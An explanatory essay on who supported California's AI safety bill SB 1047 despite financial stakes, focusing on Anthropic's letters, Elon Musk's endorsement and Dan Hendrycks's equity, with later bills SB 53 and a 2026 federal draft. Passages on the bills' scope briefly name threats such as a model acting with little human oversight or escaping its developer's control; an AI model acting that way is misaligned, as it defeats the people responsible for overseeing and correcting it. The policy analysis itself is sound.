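# Tech figures who supported California's AI safety bill SB 1047 despite their financial stakes

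## The bill, its opponents and what a financial stake can show

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most large AI companies and many of the venture capital firms that invest in AI opposed it. Supporters with money or careers in AI included Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI; the AI developer Anthropic, which had reservations; and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. Endorsements like these seem to deserve extra weight, since someone who supports a law that could cost them money probably means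 it. How much extra weight they deserve depends on what the bill would have done and whom it would have affected.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed the main duties on whoever trained a "covered model". This was a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A developer who fine-tuned a covered model, which means training it further on new data, took on the same duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

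The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them, and other harms of comparable gravity.

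Under the bill, before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for preventing critical harm that set out tests, safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies of an openly released model running on other people's machines. The developer had to publish the SSP, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release it had to assess the model for critical harm and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer had to report safety incidents to the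 attorney general within 72 hours. It could not punish employees for telling the state about concerns over critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and injunctions.

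How much of this was new is disputed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly clarified what such care means. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, disagreed, telling Wiener that the bill would have widened liability considerably because developers' contracts with their users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That bar matters less for the harms in question, since the victims of a weapon or a blackout have seldom signed a contract with the developer. But the audits, the published SSPs and the penalties tied to training costs were new on any reading.

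### The August amendments, the votes and the veto

Until August the text was stricter in most respects. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty of "reasonable care", removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. He also limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, a change Anthropic had asked for. This removed much of the state's power to act against a developer before any harm has happened. Brookings describes the result as a ban on suing before harm is done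 or imminent. The final text allows slightly more than that, because it lists injunctions as a separate remedy without the condition. Calvin notes that California courts already grant injunctions against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury.

The Senate had passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it a day later by 30 to 9, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On 28 August, Wiener's office announced the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though the August amendments had softened it.

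Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models may turn out just as dangerous. It would also hold a large model to strict standards even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities are heading. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he allowed that the state might have to act alone. Wiener replied, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. This is accurate but a weak rebuttal, since a threshold based on size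 can catch harmless uses of big models and miss dangerous uses of small ones.

A year later Wiener carried a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

### Who opposed it, and what they had at stake

OpenAI, Google and Meta had a direct stake because they train models at or near the size the bill covered and would have borne its audits, paperwork and liability. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that safety rules for frontier models affect national security and belong with the federal government, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (OpenAI, 2024). He did not argue from OpenAI's own costs. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill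 This AI Bill* reports that Google warned of "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta, which gives away its Llama models and had seen them downloaded more than 300 million times, also argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what others did with them.

The investors' stake came from the companies they owned. Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI firms. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter with more than 140 founders; about half of the companies it supports were in AI, according to a Politico report that Geek News Central reprinted in *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) represents the whole industry. In a letter of 6 August,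 NVCA (2024) counted $159 billion in venture funding for California AI start-ups since 2020, and on 12 September it asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Few of those start-ups would have trained a covered model, so in theory the bill did not threaten most of this money. Andreessen Horowitz answered that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, that the threshold would cover more firms as training runs grew, and that start-ups building on free models from Meta and others would suffer if those models were no longer released. These points were reasonable, but the firm was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would come under the law. The duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer by the size of the training run. The firm was half right about fine-tuning, because the text of early August set a minimum number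 of operations but no minimum cost. Wiener added a minimum cost two weeks later. NVCA's letter was weaker. It attacked a test for "hazardous capability", although the June version of the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) already used "critical harm" and "reasonable assurance". The opponents' financial stakes are a reason to check their arguments against the text, but they do not make those arguments false.

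Supporters of the bill usually went further and treated the stakes as an explanation of the opposition. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argues that the industry does not want regulation, and especially not liability. Sunny Gandhi of the youth group Encode Justice, another sponsor, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". An opinion piece in The Guardian faulted the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li for attacking the bill in *Fortune* without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz backs her AI start-up. After the veto, Newsom chose Li to lead a group of researchers on future rules. Her company had raised $230 million (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024).

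Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who opposed the bill, called it "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or some of the firms in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued in Midha (2024), *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, that large companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to get vague definitions interpreted in their favor and small ones do not. But OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would be the obvious beneficiaries, opposed the bill. The charge could still be true of one large developer that expected to cope better than the rest.

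Others attacked the supporters' motives. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of groups behind the bill as "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risk from AI. Critics accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest over his equity in an AI company, and he gave the equity up. The blog Astral Codex Ten put the equity's value at about $20 million.

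### The sponsors' list and the governor's silence

On the day of the veto, the three sponsors, the third being Economic Security California Action, issued a closing press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They listed a coalition that included more than 70 academic researchers, naming Hinton and Bengio, more than 120 "employees at frontier AI companies", and a few start-ups that build or use AI, such as Imbue, Magic.Dev and Notion, alongside unions, Hollywood artists and 77% of California voters. They then described Anthropic's and Musk's positions in a separate, more carefully worded sentence. They wrote that Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance" and that Musk had "praised" it, as had Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

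The care was justified in Anthropic's case. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes the company as a cautious supporter, but Brice reported that it had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final text. The sponsors also offered journalists interviews with three AI company employees, all of whom had already left OpenAI. The sponsors did not specify what any of these people or firms stood to lose.

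None of the names appears in Newsom's veto message. He mentions the bill's author and disagrees with unnamed people who think there is no problem to solve, but he names no company or scientist on either side. The message cannot show whether the endorsements or the opponents' money influenced him, and a governor would be unlikely to admit in a veto message that money had.

### Why an unexpected endorsement can carry more information

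A statement against interest is one that people would be expected to avoid making because it could harm their own interests. The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the logic for political advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). A decision maker who cannot study a question in full asks an adviser, who answers only yes or no. If the adviser is known to lean towards no, the decision maker learns little from a no, but a yes means that the adviser saw something strong enough to overcome the lean. A biased adviser can therefore be more useful than a neutral one, provided the decision maker knows the direction of the bias.

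It is hard to tell whether a regulation would hurt or help a company it regulates. The title of the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which helped bootleggers by closing their legal competitors for a day. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, published the same year by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, described how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule burdens its competitors more, because prices rise or customers switch. A company might therefore back an AI safety law because it already writes safety protocols and its rivals would have to start. SB 1047 exempted small newcomers, so it was poorly suited to shutting them out, but the motive is easier to imagine among the few companies that could afford to train a covered model.

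Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Of 200 bills, 100 are good and 100 are bad, so a bill picked at random has a 50% chance of being good. One firm dislikes regulation and backs 40% of the good bills and 10% of the bad ones, opposing the rest. Of the 50 bills it backs, 40 are good, so its support raises the probability that a bill is good from 50% to 80%. Of the 150 it opposes, 60 are good, so its opposition lowers the probability only to 40%. A second firm gains when regulation burdens its rivals, and it backs 60% of the good bills and 50% of the bad ones. Of the 110 bills it backs, 60 are good, or about 55%. The second firm backs more of the good bills than the first does, but its support is almost no evidence that a bill is good, because it backs bad bills nearly as often.

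Sincerity alone does not help either. A supporter may be willing to give up a fortune for a bill but unable to tell good bills from bad. If they back 20% of each, their support leaves the probability that the bill is good at 50%.

The number of opponents is stronger evidence against a bill if they judged it independently. If six firms of the first type each reached their own judgment and all opposed a bill, the probability that it was good would fall to about 8%, but if all six followed one shared interest, they would count as a single firm and the probability would be 40%. The opponents of SB 1047 were somewhere in between. They had different businesses, but OpenAI wrote that it was joining other labs and developers in opposing the bill. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who also opposed it, thanked Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz for organizing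 "significant community efforts" against it. Supporters who share an employer, a social circle or a worry are likewise weaker evidence than the same number of independent supporters.

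## Anthropic's two letters on the bill

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected SB 1047 to apply to it and wrote two letters about the bill, four weeks apart. The first, dated 23 July 2024, was a formal "Support if Amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed, and said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some. Axios, which had the letter exclusively, led its report with Anthropic's refusal to support the bill as written.

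### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic accepted the purpose of the bill. It thought AI models would probably become capable of catastrophic harm soon, and did not believe private companies had strong enough incentives to prevent such harm. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", which was that each developer of a covered model should have a written safety plan (its SSP), be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work.

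Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue for large penalties over an SSP it considered inadequate, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate SSP looked like. Its own version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic said a new agency with no experience building AI models could easily demand the wrong things.

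Anthropic proposed liability after a catastrophe instead. Each company would write and publish its own SSP. The state could step in beforehand only if a company had no SSP, did not follow it, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor SSP contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer should have a duty to try.

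The weakness of this plan is that damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a company owns, and liability beyond that amount does not deter it further.

The letter also contained more than a dozen narrower requests. The table compares the most important ones with the final text.

| What Anthropic requested | What the final text contained |
|---|---|
| Little pre-harm enforcement | Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but also injunctions and yearly outside audits |
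| The quality of an SSP as a factor in liability | Included |
| No Frontier Model Division | No such division, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| No mention of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| A fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | A threshold of $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| No duty on cloud providers to check their customers | The duty remained |
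| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it, and none for contractors | Broader protection remained |
| Less demanding rules on repeatable tests | Records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | Other harms of comparable gravity still counted |

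Senator Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns, according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Anthropic described the result as "halfway" between its own version and the original bill. Both descriptions are fair, since Wiener granted most of the request Anthropic had argued for at greatest length but refused several others that would mainly have made compliance easier.

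The whistleblower request is the hardest to justify on safety grounds. Anthropic feared spurious complaints that would leak trade secrets. But under Anthropic's wording, the bill would not have protected an employee who believed that the company was following its SSP but that the SSP was too weak. That employee would have had only the existing protections in California's labor code.

### Whether the August letter was an endorsement

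On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill had improved to the point where "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

Amodei listed three benefits of the bill. First, companies would have to adopt SSPs and be honest about them. At the time, some companies had no SSP, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Second, linking liability to the quality of the SSP would give developers a reason to prevent others from misusing their models. Third, this link would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, which was still young.

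Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about the parts of the bill that still allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care", so the state might indirectly prescribe safety measures. He also objected to the attorney general's power to seek injunctions, the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. He thought these burdens would probably be manageable if officials used their powers with restraint, and that the bill overall "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". He would have preferred federal rules in theory, but he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

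Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in the letter. He offered the pros and cons to help inform the governor's decision. A year later, Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill, writing in *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), "We encourage California to pass it". By that standard, the August letter was a favorable assessment, not an endorsement. Amodei later described it in slightly stronger terms, calling it a letter of cautious support in a December 2026 post that appeared in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He added that he had telephoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

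Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported support with "some reservations", and ThePrint quoted both the favorable sentence and the one about uncertainty. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote that Anthropic had "dithered" over an earlier version before coming out in support. The sponsors said Anthropic believed the bill was "good on balance", which was close to the letter but left out Anthropic's uncertainty.

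### What Anthropic stood to lose and gain

Anthropic would have faced the same audits, penalties and liability as the other large developers. Its position also risked angering investors. In the 凤凰网 translation, Amodei recalls that one investor made extreme, mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright. He does not name the investor, and nobody else has confirmed the story.

On the other hand, compliance would have cost Anthropic little compared with a company starting from nothing. In July it had described SSPs as broadly similar to its own policy, which it had already applied to two product launches. It had found the policy a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. The bill would also have made Anthropic's caution less of a handicap by requiring competitors without such a policy to write one. Anthropic markets itself as the safety-minded AI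 company, so opposing the best-known AI safety bill in the country would have damaged its reputation. These gains are real, but none is large. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had similar policies, and 16 companies had promised in May 2024 to publish theirs.

### A regulated company that found the bill workable

Supporters of the bill could best use Anthropic's August letter to counter the claim that no AI company could operate under the bill. Anthropic had already run a policy like an SSP and knew what the work involved. It had also rejected an earlier version of the bill, which suggests that it was responding to what the bill contained.

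However, Anthropic's acceptance came after Wiener had rewritten the bill, partly at the company's request, so it is weaker evidence about the version that supporters had been defending in June. It also covers only "companies like ours". Neither letter discusses openly released models, the subject of Meta's main objection. Anthropic had also already paid to develop a safety policy, so its judgment is a poor guide to what one would cost a new company.

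### The charge of regulatory capture

Alexander thought the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". Their opposition rules out a joint plan by the big AI companies, but it does not clear Anthropic. The companies took roughly the positions one would expect if the bill had burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, with the rivals opposing it and Anthropic supporting it.

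The July requests are better evidence. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted the law to require its own practices, but Anthropic asked the state not to prescribe what an SSP contained. It also wanted officials to be able to raise the threshold for covered models, which would have left fewer developers covered, and it wanted to exempt all but the most expensive fine-tuning. Each of these changes would have reduced the burden on competitors. Amodei also says he nearly persuaded other AI companies to soften their opposition, which would be odd if Anthropic meant the law to hurt them, but this rests on his word alone.

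So the theory of raising rivals' costs explains the letters poorly. They are much more consistent with a simpler kind of self-interest, in which a company that expects some regulation tries to make it lighter for everyone, including itself.

### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

That simpler motive worried some safety advocates. Zeff's article ran under a headline stating that California had weakened the bill "taking advice from Anthropic", and noted that the state would have less power to hold AI companies to account. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the Center for AI Safety, a group allied with the bill, stated more mildly that Wiener had proposed the amendments in response to various stakeholders, including Anthropic.

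The amendments almost certainly weakened the bill, but people dispute whether a stronger version could have become law. Amodei argues in the 2026 post that it never had a chance. He and his colleagues had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all the large companies hated it. He believes that advocates misread the politics and, by pushing too strong a bill, helped create the anti-regulation coalition of the following two years. Amodei himself spent several hours a day on the bill for weeks, drafted alternative structures for it, and wrote most of the July letter.

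The outcome supports him only in part. Newsom vetoed even the softened bill, so it is hard to believe he would have signed the original. But the amendments did not win over the opponents. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to a threshold based on model size, which Anthropic had not asked Wiener to replace. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic was not yet a large company in 2024, so its favorable letter could not have met the condition he thought decisive. The concessions achieved less than Anthropic had hoped, although nobody could have been sure of that in July. They may have helped in the longer term, since a law built around published safety plans passed a year later.

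### SB 53 and the accusation from the White House

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower transparency bill, on 8 September 2025. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many others already followed.

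Several requests that had failed in 2024 succeeded with SB 53. Companies got 15 days to report an incident. Amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. But the bill lacked the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version earlier, and that Wiener had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to take a neutral position.

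The light burden SB 53 placed on Anthropic does not by itself explain why the company backed it. By Anthropic's account, the law would have placed little burden on Google DeepMind and OpenAI either, since they had similar practices, but they did not back it. OpenAI did not say it could "live with it" until after the bill had passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

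Anthropic's support for state regulation also drew political criticism. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, would have preferred a federal standard, and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

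Clark had the stronger argument about SB 53, because the law placed its main duties on large developers. Sacks had a stronger case about influence, because Anthropic had helped to shape two California bills, and Amodei himself credits SB 53 with opening the way for stronger proposals in other states. But that influence is regulatory capture only if the rules serve the company at the public's expense, which Sacks asserted without showing how. He continued his criticism in 2026, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

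### The federal draft of 2026

In August 2024 Amodei had written that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Anthropic moved in that direction from June 2026, advocating mandatory testing and audits and a government power to block dangerous models. It also broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic would have had no reason to take these positions if it simply wanted the lightest possible rules.

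On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

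Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim thought the draft read as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, though he praised its provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 on behalf of one of its sponsors, said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

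Hashim and Calvin thought Anthropic was protecting itself from the state, which is nearly the reverse of Sacks's accusation that it was using the state against its competitors. Their version agrees better with the record. In 2024 Anthropic had resisted pre-harm enforcement and broad powers for a new agency, and in 2026 it wanted officials to go through a judge before acting against its models. By then it had new reason to worry about official discretion, because the federal government had used an export control order to suspend access to two of its models. Even with that episode in mind, Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a government facing a dangerous model must be able to block it first and argue in court afterwards.

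Anthropic's account of the draft changed over the following weeks. A spokesperson first defended it to Politico as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei went further in December, writing that the draft should never have looked like a complete bill, that it overrode state law too broadly, and that he had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass legislation. His description is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's call for Congress to act on it.

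By then Amodei had published five principles for AI legislation, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He now promised to support internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI systems that help build their successors, and a power to hold back unsafe models. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

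He still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that can block any model it likes never has to justify itself and may become lax, whereas one that must convince a judge has to be rigorous. He admitted that Anthropic had some bias but asked critics not to dismiss such arguments as company interest. His argument is reasonable, but it does not answer Calvin's most specific complaint, which was that the draft required judges to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but did not instruct them to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

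## Elon Musk's public endorsement

On Monday 26 August 2024, two days before the Assembly vote, Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on X, his social media platform. He called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but wrote that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". His only stated reason, as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, was that for more than 20 years he had wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate anything else that is "a potential risk to the public".

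The reason Musk gave would support almost any law on AI safety. He did not mention any provision of SB 1047 or the amendments Wiener had made that month. The sponsors later wrote that he had "praised" the bill, but he recommended passing it without praising anything in it.

Business Insider reported that in follow-up posts Musk called his support a "bitter pill" and said he was "just being consistent". He also pointed out that the bill would affect his own AI company, xAI, whose team was "primarily in Palo Alto".

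Musk may have found the bill hard to endorse partly because Wiener wrote it. In July, Musk had announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas. He was angry about a new state law that stops school districts from making staff tell parents when a child changes gender identification. Wiener replied publicly that Musk had benefited from the state's subsidies, according to KQED. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reports that after the endorsement, Wiener said he and Musk were not fans of each other but had "common ground" on AI safety.

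Party loyalty does not explain the post either. Musk was supporting Donald Trump for president, but *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) had reported in June that the bill's backers wanted a state law partly because Trump might cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Several prominent California Democrats opposed the bill. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, sent her letter against it on the day of Musk's post, according to Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters*.

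### What xAI stood to lose and gain

Musk had launched xAI in July 2023. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill would have applied to xAI even if he carried out his pledge to leave California for Texas. xAI had also just opened a large AI training cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, which made it more likely to train models above the $100 million threshold.

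Compliance might have taken xAI more work than it took its competitors. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) notes that Musk's AI projects had often gone ahead with fewer safeguards than those of rivals. A company that has done less testing has more to build before it can satisfy an auditor. Musk also risked annoying investors he needed, since Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most active opponents, had invested in xAI that May.

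But Musk had reasons to welcome trouble for OpenAI. The company was ahead of xAI and had come out against the bill five days before his post. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and recruited its first chief scientist, but later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. By August 2024 he had sued the company twice (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). If the law had delayed OpenAI's next model by a few months, xAI would have had more time to catch up.

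### Musk's record before xAI

Musk supported regulating AI before he founded xAI. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that they should regulate AI before it did harm, because reacting afterward would be too late. He gave millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which supported SB 1047. In March 2023 he and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20%, according to The Washington Times (2024).

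He launched xAI four months after signing that letter. The two acts are compatible, though Axios took the launch as a sign that his motives were more complicated than a wish for regulation. Someone can believe that everyone should slow down and also that a developer who slows down alone only leaves the field to others. It would then be sensible to keep building while asking for a law that binds everybody, which is roughly what Musk did. The weak safeguards are harder to excuse. Testing a model properly sets a developer back far less than not building it, so a worried developer could have matched its rivals' precautions and stayed in the race.

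### Dan Hendrycks and the Gray Swan equity

Musk was closely linked to the people behind the bill through Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who became xAI's safety adviser in 2023. In 2021, while still a doctoral student, Hendrycks had predicted on an online forum that Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, according to TIME. Hendrycks played a big role in drafting SB 1047, which his center's lobbying arm sponsored. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that xAI paid him $1 a year and gave him no equity, so he had no direct financial interest in the company's success.

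The accusation of a conflict of interest concerned a different company, Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing the security of AI models. In July 2024, three days after Gray Swan launched publicly, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks was a co-founder and that the company's products seemed well placed to supply the data that the bill's audits would require. He might therefore profit from a bill he had helped write.

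The company denied this within a week. Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, had not designed its products for the bill's audits, and would not become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The critics had a fair point, because a company's plans can change once a law creates a market. Hendrycks answered it as convincingly as he could by giving up his stake in Gray Swan. The stake may have been worth a great deal, although the $20 million estimate is speculative for a business that had barely launched. Giving it up is good evidence that he was not promoting the bill to make money from the company, but weaker evidence that the bill was good, since he had helped write it and would naturally think well of it.

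Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI matters more for judging Musk. Hendrycks probably influenced Musk's view of the bill, though neither has described how. If Musk relied on Hendrycks's judgment, his support was not independent of the Center for AI Safety's. The bill's thresholds and duties were the same for xAI as for OpenAI, though sceptics could object that an adviser to xAI had helped write rules for its competitors.

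### How supporters and sceptics used the post

Supporters were pleased to have Musk because opponents had presented the bill as an attempt by Democrats to hold back technology. Musk builds rockets, electric cars and AI models, and he dislikes California's government. His support shows that an enthusiast for technology can want the bill. But it isn't evidence that the bill would leave the pace of AI development unchanged, because he had asked for a pause only 17 months earlier and might have welcomed some delay.

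Some supporters gave Musk's endorsement little weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had previously worked at OpenAI, listed Musk among the bill's backers and added "for whatever that's worth" (Aaronson, *In Support of SB 1047*).

Some replies to Musk were sceptical. Ari Paul, founder of the investment firm BlockTower Capital, said that Musk had finished his data center and "now want[s] a regulatory moat", a legal barrier protecting xAI from competition. Bindu Reddy, who runs the start-up Abacus.AI, thought it was too early to pass a law when no one yet understood how AI could be dangerous, and she asked why Musk would want to hurt xAI's prospects. Both replies appear in a news item reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

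Paul's theory does not match SB 1047 well. The bill regulated models, so finishing the data center early would not have exempted xAI. It also would not have kept many newcomers out, since it exempted the small ones, and a company able to pay for a covered model could also afford to write a safety plan.

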